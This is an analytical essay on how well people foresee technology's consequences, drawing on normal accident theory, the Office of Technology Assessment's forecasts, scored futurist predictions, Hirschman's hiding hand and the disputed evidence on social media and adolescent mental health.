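Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, explains the theory with two properties of systems. The first is *interactive complexity*. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault at one station holds up the next, and the cause is obvious. In a complex system, seemingly unrelated parts affect one another because they sit close together, share a power supply or a pipe, or feed back into each other. For example, a chemical plant that reuses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one is complex.

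The second property is *tight coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while operators of some other designs had fifteen minutes or more.

Perrow placed systems on a grid according to these two properties:

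| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, rail transport, power grids | nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Only the systems at the top right of the grid are prone to normal accidents. A dam failure may be unstoppable, but its cause is usually plain. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Systems can also move on the grid. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when better technology let controllers separate aircraft into narrow routes. Perrow later named financial markets, genetic engineering and software as possible additions to the top right, and other writers have proposed AI systems.

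A normal accident requires several small failures. Perrow counted four at Three Mile Island, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Designers cannot test every combination of failures. A plant with 1,000 valves has about 41 billion possible sets of four, and although nearly all are harmless, nobody can tell in advance which are dangerous. The nuclear industry trained its operators for accidents with a single main cause.

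In the second edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999), Perrow explains that a normal accident need not be frequent, just as death is normal for each of us although it happens only once. Most accidents, including most serious ones, come from the failure of a component that somebody could have maintained, replaced or designed better. Perrow judged that none of the best-known disasters of the 1980s was a normal accident. He attributed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes.

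Bhopal, where the leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, led Charles Perrow to ask why such catastrophes are so rare. They require a large release, wind in the right direction, and many people nearby who have no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in twenty years at American plants that could have been as bad as Bhopal if the other conditions had been present. The fact that none became a catastrophe offers limited reassurance, because even if each had a one in six chance of doing so, all 17 would pass without one about 5 per cent of the time.

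### How safeguards add new failures

Engineers usually protect a system by adding parts to it, such as a second pump, an alarm or an automatic shutdown. This works well as long as the main part and its backup fail for separate reasons. Suppose a pump fails once in every 100 times operators need it. Two independent pumps will both fail once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 900 times, and adding a third pump exposed to the same cause reduces that only to about once in 1,000. At Three Mile Island, two shut valves made all the backup pumps useless.

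Each added safety feature also brings parts that can fail or mislead. The lamp that misled the operators at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. The company had installed it after the relief valve failed earlier, when the control room had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open. At Chernobyl, the reactor exploded while operators were testing a safety measure meant to keep the cooling pumps running through a power cut.

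In his book, Perrow quotes E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who complained that every proposed cure for shared failures added components and complexity. His complaint is a good reason to count the new ways a system could fail before adding a safeguard, but it does not show that safeguards do more harm than good. The containment building at Three Mile Island was also a safeguard, and it kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

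### The case for high reliability

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that good organisation can make up for the risks of complex technology. In the organisations they studied, leaders put safety first, crews train constantly and report their errors, and authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

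This last practice directly answers a contradiction Perrow saw in running such systems. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the top, while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the fault, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. The carriers apparently do, by switching between the two. But a carrier can usually send an approaching aircraft round again, whereas an operator can't pause a reactor's heat production. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic". Engineers can remove some hazards from a design altogether, and Perrow's case against adding more safeguards does not address that option.

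The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes his summary of the optimistic theory, which holds that "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies". Nuclear weapons should be a favorable case for that theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful.

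Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by the safeguards. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber armed with nuclear weapons flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the bomber hit the base, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

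Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that commanders and units had interests to protect, so they often hid mistakes or drew the wrong lessons from them. The Berkeley school can still point out that each close call ended safely, while Sagan's readers can attribute that to luck. The lack of any accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the matter, because a small yearly risk would probably have produced the same record. UNIDIR makes a similar point with the example of a turkey, whose long experience of being fed gives it no warning that it will be killed for Thanksgiving.

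### Testing the theory

Perrow made one prediction that others could check. He wrote in 1981 that the American nuclear industry had had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island and should expect about sixteen more in the next five years. Some certainly occurred. The Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically in 1983, and Davis-Besse lost all the water to its steam generators for several minutes in 1985. Whether there were sixteen depends on what counts as a near accident, which Perrow did not define. No other American power reactor has melted down in more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979.

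That record counts against the pessimistic reading of the theory, but not against the claim that such accidents are inevitable. Any event with a fixed chance above zero, such as the failure of a well-built dam, is inevitable given enough time, so the claim rules out very little unless it includes an accident rate.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's own treatment of mining supports the complaint about definitions, since his chart puts it among the complex systems while the text beside it lists it as linear. With definitions this loose, a researcher could reclassify a system after an accident to make the theory fit. Hopkins adds that later attempts to expand the theory by bringing in organisational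 interests and power, as Sagan did, actually replace it.

Frederick Wolf, an American management researcher, tried to measure the theory's terms in *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), a study of 70 American petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. He used a refinery's resources as an indicator of coupling, since a plant with more money and staff has more slack, and compared them with its reliability, judged by its accidental releases of dangerous substances. The two were related (p = 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship about once in 100 such samples. Perrow welcomed earlier work on the industry by Wolf and a colleague as support for the theory.

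The result is evidence that resources matter, but "validated" in the title is too strong. A refinery with more money also replaces worn pipes sooner, so it would have fewer ordinary component failures even if Perrow's theory were wrong. Similarly, a more complex refinery has more parts that can fail. One with twice as many valves should have about twice as many leaks, even without unexpected interactions. The theory would have specific support only if accidents increased faster than the number of parts and investigators showed that the extra accidents involved several interacting failures.

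The year 2000 computer problem was an unplanned test of Perrow's theory on a much larger scale. Disasters were rare, but this proved little because programmers had already repaired most of the date errors in the world's computers. Many systems still failed, including cash machines and some power plants, and Perrow noticed that these failures did not spread. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, himself included, had thought.

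### Why surprises in a tuned system are usually bad

Normal accident theory offers a reason to expect more harmful surprises than beneficial ones from some technologies. Engineers adjust a reactor until temperature, pressure and flow are close to their best values, so an unplanned change in any direction is likely to make things worse.

A toy calculation illustrates this and its limits. Suppose a system loses *d*² units of output when it is a distance *d* from its best setting. If it starts at the best setting, an unforeseen shift of 2 in either direction reduces output by 4 units, so every surprise is harmful. If it starts 5 away, it is already losing 25 units. A shift of 2 toward the best setting reduces the loss to 9, a gain of 16, while a shift of 2 away increases it to 49, a further loss of 24. If both directions are equally likely, half the surprises are beneficial, but the average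 effect is still a loss of 4.

As with new uses for the phonograph, the average improves if people can reject the bad shifts and keep the good ones. The poorly adjusted system then gains 8 on average, while the well-adjusted one can only get back to where it started. Loose coupling gives people the time to do this, which is why Perrow could write that universities value unexpected interactions. The history of penicillin also fits, since a stray mould spoiled only one of Fleming's culture plates and he could take as long as he liked to examine it.

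A surprise that is bad for one purpose may be good for another. Sildenafil worked poorly as an angina drug but was then sold for its side effect. Useful surprises also occur in tightly coupled systems. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators kept water moving through the damaged core with two pumps not designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate without it. Perrow himself wrote that most things that go wrong in a complex plant do not matter, and he ended his encyclopedia article by asking for more research on how people find unplanned ways around a failure.

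Perrow's cases, like the European Environment Agency's, include only things that went wrong, so they cannot show what share of surprises turn out badly. He noted a similar flaw in official inquiries, where investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both and ran safely. As with drugs, harms were also more likely to be recorded than benefits. American utilities had to report events that might affect safety to the NRC, but no rule required them to report unplanned interactions that did some good.

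## The Office of Technology Assessment and scored forecasts

Perrow thought nobody could list every dangerous combination of faults in a reactor beforehand, but the US Congress was more hopeful about foreseeing the effects of technology in general. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the probable good and bad effects of new technologies. *Technology assessment* is an organised attempt to foresee a technology's effects so as to inform policy. OTA's mandate covered benefits as well as harms, while drug regulators and the NRC mainly had to look for harms.

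### An early-warning office

Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign for OTA, wanted Congress to manage the side effects of technology, especially on the environment. Many of his colleagues wanted independent advice on matters such as supersonic aircraft and missile defence, because the White House had its own scientists and Congress had little such advice. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the desire for independent advice did more to create the agency. As a result, OTA mostly answered questions from congressional committees and did little independent early warning.

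Some critics called the idea "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that Congress should make polluters pay a fee instead. But a fee works only once people know that something pollutes, so it would have done nothing about CFCs before 1974.

OTA's assistant director, Blair (1994), in *Technology Assessment*, describes how a typical study worked:

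1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study, and OTA settled its scope with other interested committees.
2. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved the proposal.
3. OTA chose a project team and an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome.
4. The team and its contractors did the research and held workshops.
5. Outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred, commented on the draft.
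6. The board checked that OTA had considered all the relevant interests, then released the report.

An OTA assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overhead. OTA did not ask the panel to agree, and its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one.

Assessors tried to anticipate effects mainly in step 4. A chapter from a 1976 OTA report, *How Can the Impacts of New Medical Technologies Be Assessed?*, divides the task into ten parts. It recommends that assessors identify and evaluate possible effects, name the likely winners and losers, look for outside events that could change the result, and consider quite different solutions to the same problem, such as preventing a disease instead of treating it. The chapter acknowledges that there was no standard method and that the social sciences offered only weak tools for predicting social effects.

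It also advises against assessing some technologies at all. Nobody can describe the effects of a technology that is too undeveloped, and an assessment of one already in wide use comes too late. The British scholar David Collingridge made this dilemma famous in 1980. Assessors therefore do best in the middle of a technology's development, and would probably have missed the CFC problem, which took four decades to come to light.

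OTA produced about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Admirers found them thorough and balanced. Critics complained that they were slow, costly and sometimes biased, and that OTA was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social effects. In 1995 Congress ended its funding, largely on the argument that other bodies could do the work, and OTA closed on 29 September (Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*). No published study appears to have checked a sample of OTA's forecasts against what happened.

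Some forecasters think accuracy is the wrong test. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This test is sensible but even harder to apply, because nobody can observe the decisions Congress would have made without OTA.

### Genetic engineering, as forecast in 1981

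The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) is easier to check than most such reports because it gives dates. It also reviews an earlier scare about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, often to make bacteria produce another species' protein.

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells behave like tumour cells, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a panel of leading researchers called for a worldwide pause in certain experiments. Participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could continue with safeguards. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules for the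 researchers it funded. The rules banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required the others to be done in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside.

By 1981 OTA had found no demonstrable harm from genetic engineering and judged most of the imagined dangers less worrying than people had thought. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported this as a finding that the early fears were ill-founded. By then the NIH had relaxed its rules enough that 85 per cent of experiments could be done at the lowest level of containment, according to *Summary*, the opening chapter of OTA's report.

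This scare is easier to judge than the one over the year 2000 bug, because the NIH dropped most of the precautions. Laboratories then ran far more experiments, and nobody has confirmed an outbreak caused by an escaped recombinant microbe. The fear that ordinary gene-splicing would accidentally create a plague was therefore probably wrong.

OTA took some dangers seriously, and supported keeping the ban on experiments such as putting genes for known toxins into bacteria. In 2001 Australian researchers reported the kind of surprise that people had feared in the 1970s. They had added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive that would control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and many that had been vaccinated. The virus infects only rodents and did not escape.

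OTA relied on a timetable from Genex, a genetic engineering company, for the expected benefits. Eight Genex scientists estimated which products engineered microbes could make, when the technology would be ready, and whether it would be cheaper than existing methods. They concluded that within 20 years it would be cheaper for all of the more than 100 products, and described their approach to costs as "extremely conservative". Their dates exclude the time needed to build factories and get official approval.

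| Product | Technology expected within | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human insulin | 5 years | US approval in 1982 |
| Human growth hormone | 5 years | US approval in 1985 |
| Hepatitis vaccine | 5 years | US approval of a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 |
| Rennin, for making cheese | 5 years | US approval in 1990 |
| Growth hormone for cattle | 5 years | US approval in 1993 |
| Epstein–Barr virus vaccine | 5 years | None within 20 years |
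| Ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze | 5 years | Still made mostly from fossil fuels |
| Gene treatment for sickle-cell disease | 15 years | First approvals in 2023 |

The table illustrates the results with some of the better-known entries and does not score the whole list. The forecasts did best for proteins that were already in use but hard to obtain in quantity. They did badly for bulk chemicals, partly because the scientists had compared costs when oil was near its highest price, and the price collapsed in 1986.

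OTA was sometimes too cautious. In one appendix, it doubted whether anyone could ever clone an adult mammal, because adult body cells might have specialised irreversibly. Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult's udder cell, was born in 1996.

Even the successful forecasts of new products missed some of the most important effects. OTA expected engineered growth hormone to be valuable because it would be plentiful. At the time, manufacturers extracted the hormone from the pituitary glands of corpses. In 1985 doctors learned that some of this hormone had infected patients with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. These infections eventually killed more than 200 people worldwide. The engineered hormone couldn't carry the disease, which turned out to be its greatest benefit.

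Interferon, a protein that helps the body resist viruses, also arrived roughly when forecast. OTA wrote in its summary that sales could reach tens of billions of dollars a year if it worked broadly against viruses and cancers, but would be much lower if it worked against only one or two viruses. It helped treat some cancers and some forms of hepatitis. From 1993 doctors also prescribed one type for multiple sclerosis, a use in neither scenario.

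The worst harm came from an ordinary product on the Genex list, the amino acid tryptophan, which people took as a sleeping aid. In 1989 about 1,500 Americans developed a painful muscle and blood disorder after taking it, and more than 30 died. Investigators traced most cases to one Japanese company, Showa Denko, which had recently switched to a new engineered strain of bacteria and reduced the carbon it used to filter the product. Nobody has settled which change, if either, was responsible for the harmful impurity. OTA had identified the right area when it noted that concern was shifting from laboratory research to industrial production, but it did not foresee this danger.

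### Scoring what arrived

The best-known scored forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 study, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

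*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The test was fairly strict, since a forecast rated 2 by seven experts and 3 by one would average 2.125 and fail. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but less than half of those in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

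Muehlhauser points out that 45 per cent is hard to interpret, because some forecasts were vague and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to predict the same innovations. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, for innovations on a separate "less likely" list, so they must have given those on the main list a chance of more than 83 per cent. They were badly overconfident, since they were right 45 per cent of the time.

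A later test covered medical technology over a much shorter period. ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates medical devices, reviewed forecasts it had made between 2007 and 2010 about proton beam therapy, a type of breast imaging, catheter-based heart valve replacement, and robot-assisted surgery. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that 15 of 20 predictions were accurate. ECRI graded its own work, and it compared the early forecasts with its updated forecasts from 2013 and 2014 instead of with final outcomes. With only 20 predictions, 15 successes would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 53 to 89 per cent, even if the predictions were independent. The errors involved two of the four technologies, which suggests that the predictions were not independent.

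ECRI concluded that frequent revision improves accuracy. This seems right, but part of the improvement comes from the fact that later forecasts don't have to look as far ahead. A forecast revised after a technology is in wide use also leaves less time to prevent harm.

Albright's score is weak evidence of how well forecasters anticipate consequences, because someone can correctly forecast that a technology will arrive without knowing what it will do. The National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread, which leaves out its effects on people. Kahn and Wiener could be right about computers in business without foreseeing their effects on jobs or privacy, much as the telephone's founders planned its network but overlooked casual conversation. Effects are also harder to score. Anyone can check whether satellites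 broadcast to homes by 2000, but a statement that a technology "may" disrupt an ecosystem is compatible with any outcome.

### The hiding hand

Albert Hirschman, who later objected to stories of perverse effects, proposed a more optimistic theory of surprises, the *hiding hand*, in 1967 after studying 11 development projects financed by the World Bank. He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. Their ignorance is useful because they would not have started if they had known the difficulties. His main example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. When the bamboo it depended on flowered and died, the managers found other supplies and began research into faster-growing plants.

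Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. If Hirschman was right, unexpected benefits should usually outweigh unexpected costs. On average, costs were 39 per cent higher than planners had forecast, and benefits were about 6 per cent lower. At those averages, a project expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 130 would cost 139 and bring 122, turning a gain of 30 into a loss of 17. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein estimated that Hirschman's idea fitted about 22 per cent of projects. In the other 78 per cent, they argued, planners had failed to foresee a bad outcome.

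In 2018 Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, replied that Flyvbjerg's tests attacked a straw man. He argued that Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems and what a project does for a country in the long run, and that comparing forecast and actual costs and benefits misses most of that. The same year, the political scientist Philipp Lepenies objected to testing the idea statistically, because Hirschman had meant it to provoke thought about how projects develop. Flyvbjerg answered that people use the hiding hand to justify going ahead with projects, so it matters how often it is true.

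The data are strong evidence against approving a project in the hope that unexpected benefits will appear. But for most of the projects with data on benefits, the benefit measured was traffic, such as the number of vehicles on a new road. The test can show that fewer people used a project than planners expected, but it would miss kinds of benefit that nobody had thought to forecast, as well as unforeseen harms to outsiders.

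Some of the disappointment would occur even if planners made no systematic errors. Suppose a government chooses between two projects, each worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. The government picks the project with the higher estimate. Three times in four at least one estimate is 14, and otherwise both are 6, so the chosen project looks worth 12 on average but delivers 10. Likewise, when people adopt the technology that looks best, it will on average do less good than they expected, even if its truly unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad.

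## Social media and young people's mental health

More than twenty years after Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, researchers still disagree about how social media has affected young people's mental health, which makes forecasts of its effects hard to score. Some hold that the platforms have made a generation of teenagers more anxious and depressed. Others think the evidence shows a small effect at most, and perhaps none for the average teenager.

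### What people expected

In Facebook's 2012 prospectus, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's mission was to make the world "more open and connected". Some early research supported this optimism. In 2007 Nicole Ellison and colleagues surveyed 286 undergraduates at Michigan State University. Those who used Facebook more had a wider circle of useful acquaintances, and the link was strongest among students with low self-esteem.

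Concerns about the psychological effects of internet use predate Facebook. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people in Pittsburgh who used the internet more in their first year or two online became slightly lonelier and more depressed, though a follow-up found that these effects had mostly faded. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. The academy had little evidence, but it issued the warning before most American teenagers owned a smartphone.

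Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, said in 2017 that the founders had wanted to take up as much of people's time and attention as they could, using likes and comments as small rewards. He said they "understood this consciously", adding, "And we did it anyway." The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch quote this in a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). A recollection from thirteen years later is weak evidence of what anyone intended, and this one is about attention, not mental health. In the same interview Parker said that God only knew what the site was doing to children's brains, which suggests that the founders had not expected it to make anyone depressed.

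### The case for harm

Between 2008 and 2018 the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media was a substantial cause of such trends, but they start with the easier question of whether the products are safe for adolescents.

Haidt and Rausch cite some harms that hardly anyone disputes. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. By 2022 Snapchat was getting about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, which is blackmail over intimate images. Their estimates of total victims are rougher. They apply the 13 per cent to all 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use social media and arrive at 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the 13 per cent figure covers only Instagram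 users aged 13 to 15.

Their evidence on depression comes partly from a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression as those who used it for less than one hour. They also argue from the consequences of being wrong. If society wrongly decides that the platforms are unsafe, children wait until 16 to open an account, but if it wrongly decides that they are safe, millions of children will be harmed. They therefore ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, where the more probable claim wins. This is a reasonable argument for caution under uncertainty, but it does not make it any more likely that the platforms cause harm.

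### The sceptical reading

The best-known figure suggesting a weak link comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2019 analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. Use of digital technology explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes, as Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) recalls. Haidt and Rausch object that this figure combines all digital media, both sexes and many kinds of outcome, and that the link between social media and depression in girls is much larger.

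The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that mental health problems may lead young people to use social media more, or differently, rather than the reverse. Studies that follow the same people over time can test this, but their results conflict. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) reports a summary of 24 such studies, in which nine found no overall link, eight found that heavier use led to worse mental health, six found this only in some groups, and one found the opposite. The article presents this as a weak case for harm, but if there were no link, only about one study in 40 would show harm by chance, far fewer than eight in 24. Something else, such as trouble at home, could still be causing both the heavy use and the distress.

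Newer studies are just as divided. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Melbourne pupils with yearly surveys. High depressive symptoms were about six percentage points more common among pupils who had used social media for over two hours a day a year earlier than among those who had used it for less than an hour, and the risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13. According to Ingram's *Social media and teen mental health*, a University of Manchester study found that time on social media did not predict later symptoms in girls or boys. Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos (2026) reviewed 55 studies for the European Commission and found no uniform link with time spent. The link with compulsive use was more consistent, though questionnaires about compulsive use partly measure distress.

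Regional differences also complicate the claim that social media has harmed young people's mental health. In eight of ten world regions, which together hold about 90 per cent of the world's population, young people's view of their own lives has improved since 2006–2010, or at least has done so relative to that of older people. Social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch, however, cite a different survey, in which the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018.

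### When Facebook arrived, and when people left

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studies Facebook's effect on students using its staggered arrival at American colleges between February 2004 and September 2006. The researchers matched the arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health, then compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at those that had not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national trends.

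Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). That is about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every 100. The effect was stronger among students who lived off campus or came from poorer families, which fits the idea that people felt worse after comparing themselves with their peers.

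The method is valid only if students at early and late colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is open to doubt because selective colleges got Facebook first, although the result held when the researchers allowed each group its own trend. The site was also very different then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that it had profiles and friends but no feed and no general photo sharing.

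*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in which people were paid to leave social media. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. A randomly chosen 27 per cent were offered $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for one. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than the one-week group, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. Among 100 people ranked by mood, the Facebook effect would move the middle person up by between two and three places.

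The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The benefit was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants shifted most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps. The trial included nobody under 18.

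Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten of them and found an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. Haidt and Rausch favour a larger analysis, which covers 32 trials.

| Evidence | What changed | Effect on mental health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
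| Allcott and colleagues | Adults left Facebook for six weeks | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues | Adults left Instagram for six weeks | 0.041 better |
| May and colleagues, 10 trials, 1,491 people | People cut down or quit | 0.25 better (depression) |
| Haidt and Rausch's preferred analysis, 32 trials, 5,544 people | People cut down or quit | 0.19 better (depression), 0.28 better (anxiety) |

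The trials in the last two rows had about 150 to 170 people each. Participants in such trials know that they have cut down, and those who have heard that social media is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. This doubt is stronger for *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), in which young adults' depression symptoms fell by about a quarter after a week's break, but nobody was randomly assigned to carry on as usual. Allcott's comparison group had also taken a week off, which may instead have shrunk the measured difference.

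The debate is mostly about teenagers, but experiments have hardly studied them. A consortium of 14 British scholars found no experiment that had reduced healthy adolescents' social media use to test whether their mental health improved (*Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a 2026 report for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT). Orben is now helping to lead such a trial in Bradford (Science Media Centre, 2026).

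### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone is very slightly worse off. It could also mean that six people in 100 are worse off by a full standard deviation, a large effect, and the other 94 are unaffected. Or 16 could be worse off by half a standard deviation, four better off by the same amount, and the other 80 unaffected.

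Social media use can explain little of the variation in depression among girls and still be associated with a large difference in risk. Suppose that a quarter of girls are heavy users, and that 30 per cent of them are depressed, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Heavy users then have double the risk, but heavy use explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most cases of depression are among the other girls.

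Small shifts in well-being also matter in large populations. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7 per cent of people would score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations would lower this to 6.8 per cent, a reduction of more than 300,000 people among 39 million American adolescents. The calculation assumes that results from adults apply to teenagers and that everyone's score rises by the same amount.

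Trials in which people quit social media may also miss the effect in question. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that participants leave for a few weeks while all their friends stay. The claimed harm comes from a whole generation using social media for years. Someone who quits alone can still hear about what is posted, miss invitations, and keep comparing herself with others. Quitting could therefore have small effects even if mass adoption had large ones.

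Felton's argument is sound, but it only removes an objection and isn't evidence of harm. The best evidence on whole communities doesn't clearly point to a much larger effect. Facebook reached entire colleges at once, and its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Four studies of high-speed internet, in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, found that mental health worsened after it arrived, especially among young women, but fast connections brought games, films and pornography as well as social media.

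### Benefits, expected and not

Social media sites were built to keep friends in touch, and teenagers report this expected benefit. In a 2024 American survey, 74 per cent of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63 per cent said it gave them a creative outlet, and 52 per cent said it made them feel accepted or supported in hard times.

Other benefits were harder to foresee. In 2014 people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads and challenged their friends to do the same, which raised about $115 million for the ALS Association, an American charity for a fatal nerve disease. Some of the money funded research that identified a gene linked to the disease.

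Using no social media may also be harmful. Young people who use it for less than an hour a day report higher well-being than those who never do, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026). Ingram describes a study in which boys who used none fared worse than heavy users by late adolescence. These findings are also correlations, and friendship may partly explain them, since a boy with few friends has less reason to open an account.

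Some users would still prefer that the platforms did not exist. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would want to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students imagined most of their campus giving up the app too, the average fell below zero for both, meaning they would have paid to be rid of it. Unlike phonograph customers, who could stop buying records, a student who quits Instagram while others stay loses touch with the people still using it.

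### Bans and verdicts

Governments have begun to restrict young people's use of social media before researchers agree on its effects. Since December 2025 Australia has required ten large platforms to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first official figures. Between December and March the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, and the share using any platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The regulator blamed poor age checks for the continued use.

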